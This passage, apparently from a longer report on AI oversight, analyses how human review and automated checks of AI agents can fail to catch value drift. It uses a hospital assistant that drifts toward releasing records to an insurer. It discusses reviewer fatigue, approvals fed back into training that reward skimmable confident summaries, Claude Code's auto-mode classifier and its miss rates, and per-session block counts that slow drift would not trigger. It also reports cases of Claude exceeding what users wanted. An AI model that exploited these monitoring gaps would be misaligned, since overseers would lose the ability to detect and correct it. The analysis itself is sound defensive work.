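A refusal stops one file from going out, but it improves the assistant only if the developers hear about it and treat it as a sign of a fault.

Reviewers' decisions may instead go straight back into training. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this could go wrong when tired overseers approve quickly and training treats their approvals as success. The system would then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, making careful review even less likely. The paper doesn't measure this effect in a deployed system. In the hospital, each careless approval of the insurer's request would raise d a little further, so poor review would add to the drift as well as miss it.

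Approvals can also shrink the band. Turan suggests, as future work, adjusting an agent's thresholds according to what reviewers always approve or always block. That would be sensible with careful reviewers, but if reviewers approve 97 per cent of everything, most deferrals would soon disappear. Some users turn deferrals off directly. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. A hospital reviewer who could click "always release to this insurer" would remove the band for those requests.

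Anthropic responded by no longer relying on people for most approvals. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate AI check lets safe commands run and blocks risky ones. The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment and did no worse in longer sessions. In an earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic cautions that it doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

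Auto mode hands control back to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. The rule responds to a pattern instead of a single case, as reviewers of a band need to do. But the count covers only one session, so drift that caused one extra block per session could continue for months without triggering it. Someone would have to add up the blocks across sessions to catch such drift.

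### Planted cases, rotation and trend reports

Defenders of the band can reply that better-organised review would solve many of these problems. Mitchell and colleagues list dozens of measures for improving review, drawn mostly from research on automation and human attention, but they cite no evidence from tests against value drift.

One proposal is to plant known errors among the cases. A reviewer who misses them gets a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted cases can reveal inattention, but not that they correct it, because the testers didn't know to expect them. Measuring attention this way is also slow. If the hospital adds four fictional requests a week that reviewers should refuse, it takes about five weeks to distinguish reviewers who catch 90 per cent of them from reviewers who catch 70 per cent.

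A 2021 study by Vosshenrich and colleagues, which Mou and colleagues used to build their simulated radiologist, supports giving reviewers breaks. Trainee radiologists got worse over each working day and partly recovered after a midday break, though they recovered less towards the end of the week. Rotating reviewers should help for the same reason, but it makes drift harder to notice. A reviewer who changes jobs every month never sees all nine of the insurer's requests, so reviewers have to use records instead of memory to compare a case with earlier ones.

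Trend reports supply that comparison. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which a person looks at related actions together. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of single commands, which hints that people engage more with a whole than with its parts. However, a user may reject a safe plan over taste, so some of that difference is unrelated to attention.

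A report on approval rates alone can miss drift when reviewers are tiring too. If reviewers in the even example gradually begin approving 28 per cent of the requests they should refuse, the approval rate stays at 50 per cent and the change doesn't appear in the report. Mitchell and colleagues recommend watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate holds steady. This might expose the problem, but planted cases would expose it more directly, because reviewers would start to miss them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such records amount to workplace surveillance, and that people may work to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

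A change of reviewers can look like drift. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers may differ less, but half that gap would still be about as large as the fall from 50 to 31 per cent. If every reviewer judges the same few fictional requests, the hospital can estimate how strict each reviewer is and allow for that in the report.

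The report must also reach someone who can pause the assistant or have it corrected. If the five reviewers pool their decisions and notice the trend in week 6, and the developers need two weeks to respond, the correction arrives less than a day before a request could have crossed the band from 0.4 to 0.6. If each reviewer relies on a separate tally, the correction arrives almost four weeks after that point.
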